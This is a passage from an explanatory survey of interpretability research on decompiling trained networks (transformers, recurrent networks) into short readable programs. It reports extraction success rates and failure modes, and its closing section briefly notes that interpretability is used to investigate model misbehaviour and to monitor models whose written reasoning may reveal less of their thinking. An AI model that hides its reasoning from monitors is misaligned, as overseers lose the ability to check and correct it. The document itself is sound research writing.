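The empty selector in the first line gives every position so far an equal share, so `a1` holds the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. After "(()", these are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Each string has exactly one start marker, so its share is the unit for counting brackets, much as the RASP reversal program used position 0 to find the length. Here the opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is still open. The second line allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four units, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is exactly zero. The last two lines pass these decisions to the output.

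The program matched the network on 99% of inputs. It is far shorter than the 892-line bracket program that Friedman and colleagues obtained, but the comparison makes it look simpler than it is, because the function in its second line is still a small neural network. The rules about four units and zero come from this function and are not written in the code. Huang and colleagues inferred them from sample inputs and outputs.

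Some programs need no such inference. One network learned to copy strings without repeated tokens, and its program consists entirely of library items and follows the two-step induction pattern described earlier.

### Which networks can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained each network on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried 108 combinations of network size and training settings and kept the network that did best on the longer inputs.

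For eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, training produced a network that handled the longer inputs, and all eight networks could be decompiled. The best networks for the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols) failed on longer inputs and could not be decompiled. The researchers also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Networks for 14 of the languages handled longer strings, and decompilation worked for 9 of those 14. It failed for the three languages whose networks did not handle longer strings.

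The table gives match accuracy in percent for some of the extracted programs, before and after the library replacements.

| Task | Lines | After pruning | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent letter (one layer) | 3 | 98 | 99 |
| Brackets up to four deep | 4 | 100 | 99 |
| Sort a list of different numbers | 5 | 95 | 90 |
| Find the majority digit in each of three interleaved strings (four layers) | 7 | 97 | 97 |
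| Reverse a string without repeated tokens (four layers) | 9 | 97 | 98 |
| Copy a string without repeated pairs | 9 | 94 | 91 |
| Count from one number to another (one layer) | 10 | 90 | 92 |
| Count from one number to another (two layers) | 11 | 94 | 86 |

Programs decompiled after training can be less accurate than the networks they came from. The sorting network sorted every test list of more than 50 tokens correctly, while its program sorted 90% of lists correctly. Two of the 22 published programs fell below the 90% threshold once library items replaced their learned parts. One is the last program in the table, and the other, from a two-layer network for the interleaved strings, dropped from 92% to 80%.

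Even so, these programs work on much longer inputs than Transformer Programs do. Friedman and colleagues' networks did poorly at reversing strings of 16 tokens, while Huang and colleagues extracted reversal programs that work on up to 150 tokens. But the tasks differ in ways that help the ordinary transformers, which produce their answers one token at a time and whose inputs contain no repeated tokens in the reversal and sorting tasks. To sort a list, such a network only has to find the next larger number at each step.

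The choice of the best network also matters. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starts on each of the eight successful tasks, they could decompile 56 of the 80. They could decompile all ten for sorting but only one for counting. Networks that generalised could not always be decompiled, and some that could be decompiled did not generalise well. For the interleaved strings, none of the ten networks reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, yet two could be decompiled. For copying strings without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

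Further training can replace a simple program with a more complicated one. After 3,300 steps, a network that copied strings without repeated pairs looked for the current token and the previous token separately and added the two scores. By the end of training, its accuracy had hardly changed, but it used a combined variable with a slot for every possible sequence of three tokens, more than 4,000 in all. Nothing in ordinary training favours the simpler version, so when training stops can affect how readable the program is.

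### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues attribute their failed extractions to the networks. They think networks that fail on longer inputs probably rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. But the extractions could also have failed because the method is weak, and the experiments contain evidence for both explanations.

They checked whether the constant divisor caused the failures by restoring the original normalisation. Most of the failed networks still needed a large share of their connections to match 90% of the original answers, so they appear complicated in other ways too.

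The method may also have failed because it had to reproduce erratic answers on long inputs. Six networks were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, replacing the normalisation still left almost no matching answers. So half of these networks seem to contain a simple program for short inputs, although that program can't explain their mistakes on long ones.

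The networks that generalised but couldn't be decompiled, which were trained on five of the languages, are harder to explain as complicated heuristics. One of these languages is the bracket language with a maximum depth of three. The method worked at depths of two, four and twelve, and changing the four to a three in the program above would give a short program for depth three. The network for that depth got every test string right, but it depended on its normalisation in a way that a constant could not reproduce. It may compute its answers differently, or it may follow much the same program in a form that the method can't decompile.

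Theory predicts the failure for another of the five, because C-RASP can't express the language, which consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. The network still got every test string right.

A better test would apply the method to networks with realistic weights and known programs, such as those in InterpBench. If the method reliably recovered those programs, its failure on another network would be stronger evidence that no short program exists for that network.

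### Programs from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time and store information in a vector called the hidden state. At each step, one function combines the old state with the new item, and another computes the output from the state. This structure is close to a program with a loop. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system called MIPS that tries to write the body of the loop automatically.

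MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task perfectly, because small networks are easier to decompile. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible. This can make the extracted code much simpler. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the code extracted without this step contained constants such as 198 and 483, while the code extracted with it just stored the last five numbers and added them.

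MIPS then makes the hidden states discrete. If they form tight clusters, it treats each cluster as a combination of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so these values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, MIPS tabulates how the states change and searches for short formulas that reproduce the table.

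One network learned to add two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit. Its hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning bit pairs to clusters and kept the one with the shortest program. The Python code that Michaud and colleagues obtained amounts to this:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits, lowest first:
    total = first digit + second digit + carry
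    write 1 if total is odd, otherwise 0
    carry = 1 if total is 2 or 3, otherwise 0
```

If both digits are 1 and there is no carry, the output is 0 and the new carry is 1. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that this method adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones longer than the test examples. That proof took manual work.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a current language model in January 2024, solved 30 when given only example inputs and outputs, and it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Today's models are much stronger, so the comparison is a poor guide to how they would perform.

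Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred in extraction, after training had succeeded. Although short programs exist for all of the following tasks, MIPS decompiled binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four.

In some cases, the method was clearly at fault. For the difference between two absolute values, noise put a few wrong entries in the table and the formula search failed, although a person could still have recognised the rule. Michaud and colleagues write that MIPS also failed only narrowly on many other tasks. But it failed on the networks for finding the most common digit because they stored information in continuous quantities, which fit neither clusters nor a grid. Such a network may still follow a simple rule, but MIPS assumes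 a finite set of states, so it can't express that rule.

MIPS did about as well as the Discrete Transformer in the comparison described earlier, so restricting the network during training did not clearly help on these tasks. MIPS also restricts the network somewhat, because it searches for the smallest network that performs perfectly. This search limits the network's size and can require training many networks.

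### Training a network to decompile others

Researchers can also train one network to recover a program from another's weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. They trained a transformer to take the compiled weights, one matrix at a time, and output the original program.

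The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of the programs it wrote, including the exact matches, computed the same function as the original. An equivalent program might use "x if x is positive, otherwise 0" where the original took the absolute value of a number that could never be negative.

Part of this success may come from overlap between the training and test sets. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the sample. Many functions in the test set had therefore probably appeared in training, even if the code was different.

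Tracr's layout also makes the task easier, because much of a program can already be read from the weights. A decompiler that is wrong 27% of the time is useful only if it also works on networks without this layout, which Thurnherr and Riesen did not test. They note that ordinary training produces dense weights without Tracr's structure, and that their decompiler has about 1,000 times as many weights as the networks it decompiles.

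Applying the method to trained networks would require many such networks with known programs. InterpBench networks would be suitable, but even at an hour of training each, 533,000 of them would take about 60 years on a single graphics processor. The decompiler would also have to recognise a program after any rotation of the residual stream. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest starting with compressed Tracr networks, in which gradient descent has trained some of the matrices. Those would be closer to ordinary networks, but most of their structure would still come from the compiler.

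### From small networks to language models

None of these methods has decompiled a language model. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because the training data contain so much grammar and factual knowledge. They think language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are the best-known example. Their method would need adapting to find such programs in most newer models, because it assumes that a model represents positions as GPT-2 does.

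Anthropic and other large research teams now put less emphasis on complete explanations. Lindsey explains that safety researchers need interpretability now, to investigate misbehaviour that has already occurred and to monitor models whose written reasoning may reveal less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These reasons don't show that a complete account is impossible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year before Anthropic did, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

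Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are optimistic about reverse-engineering. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the apparent tangle in ordinary networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. After architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to improve learning, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. If this holds more widely, some gains in readability may come without any loss of performance. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and extends it to most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

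In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons in language models' feed-forward layers are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. This makes it more plausible that one could decompile an ordinary model without first retraining it under restrictions. But a decompiler would need more than a description of when each neuron is active. It would also need the exact value each neuron computes and how later layers combine millions of such values, and nobody has shown that the resulting program would be short enough to read.
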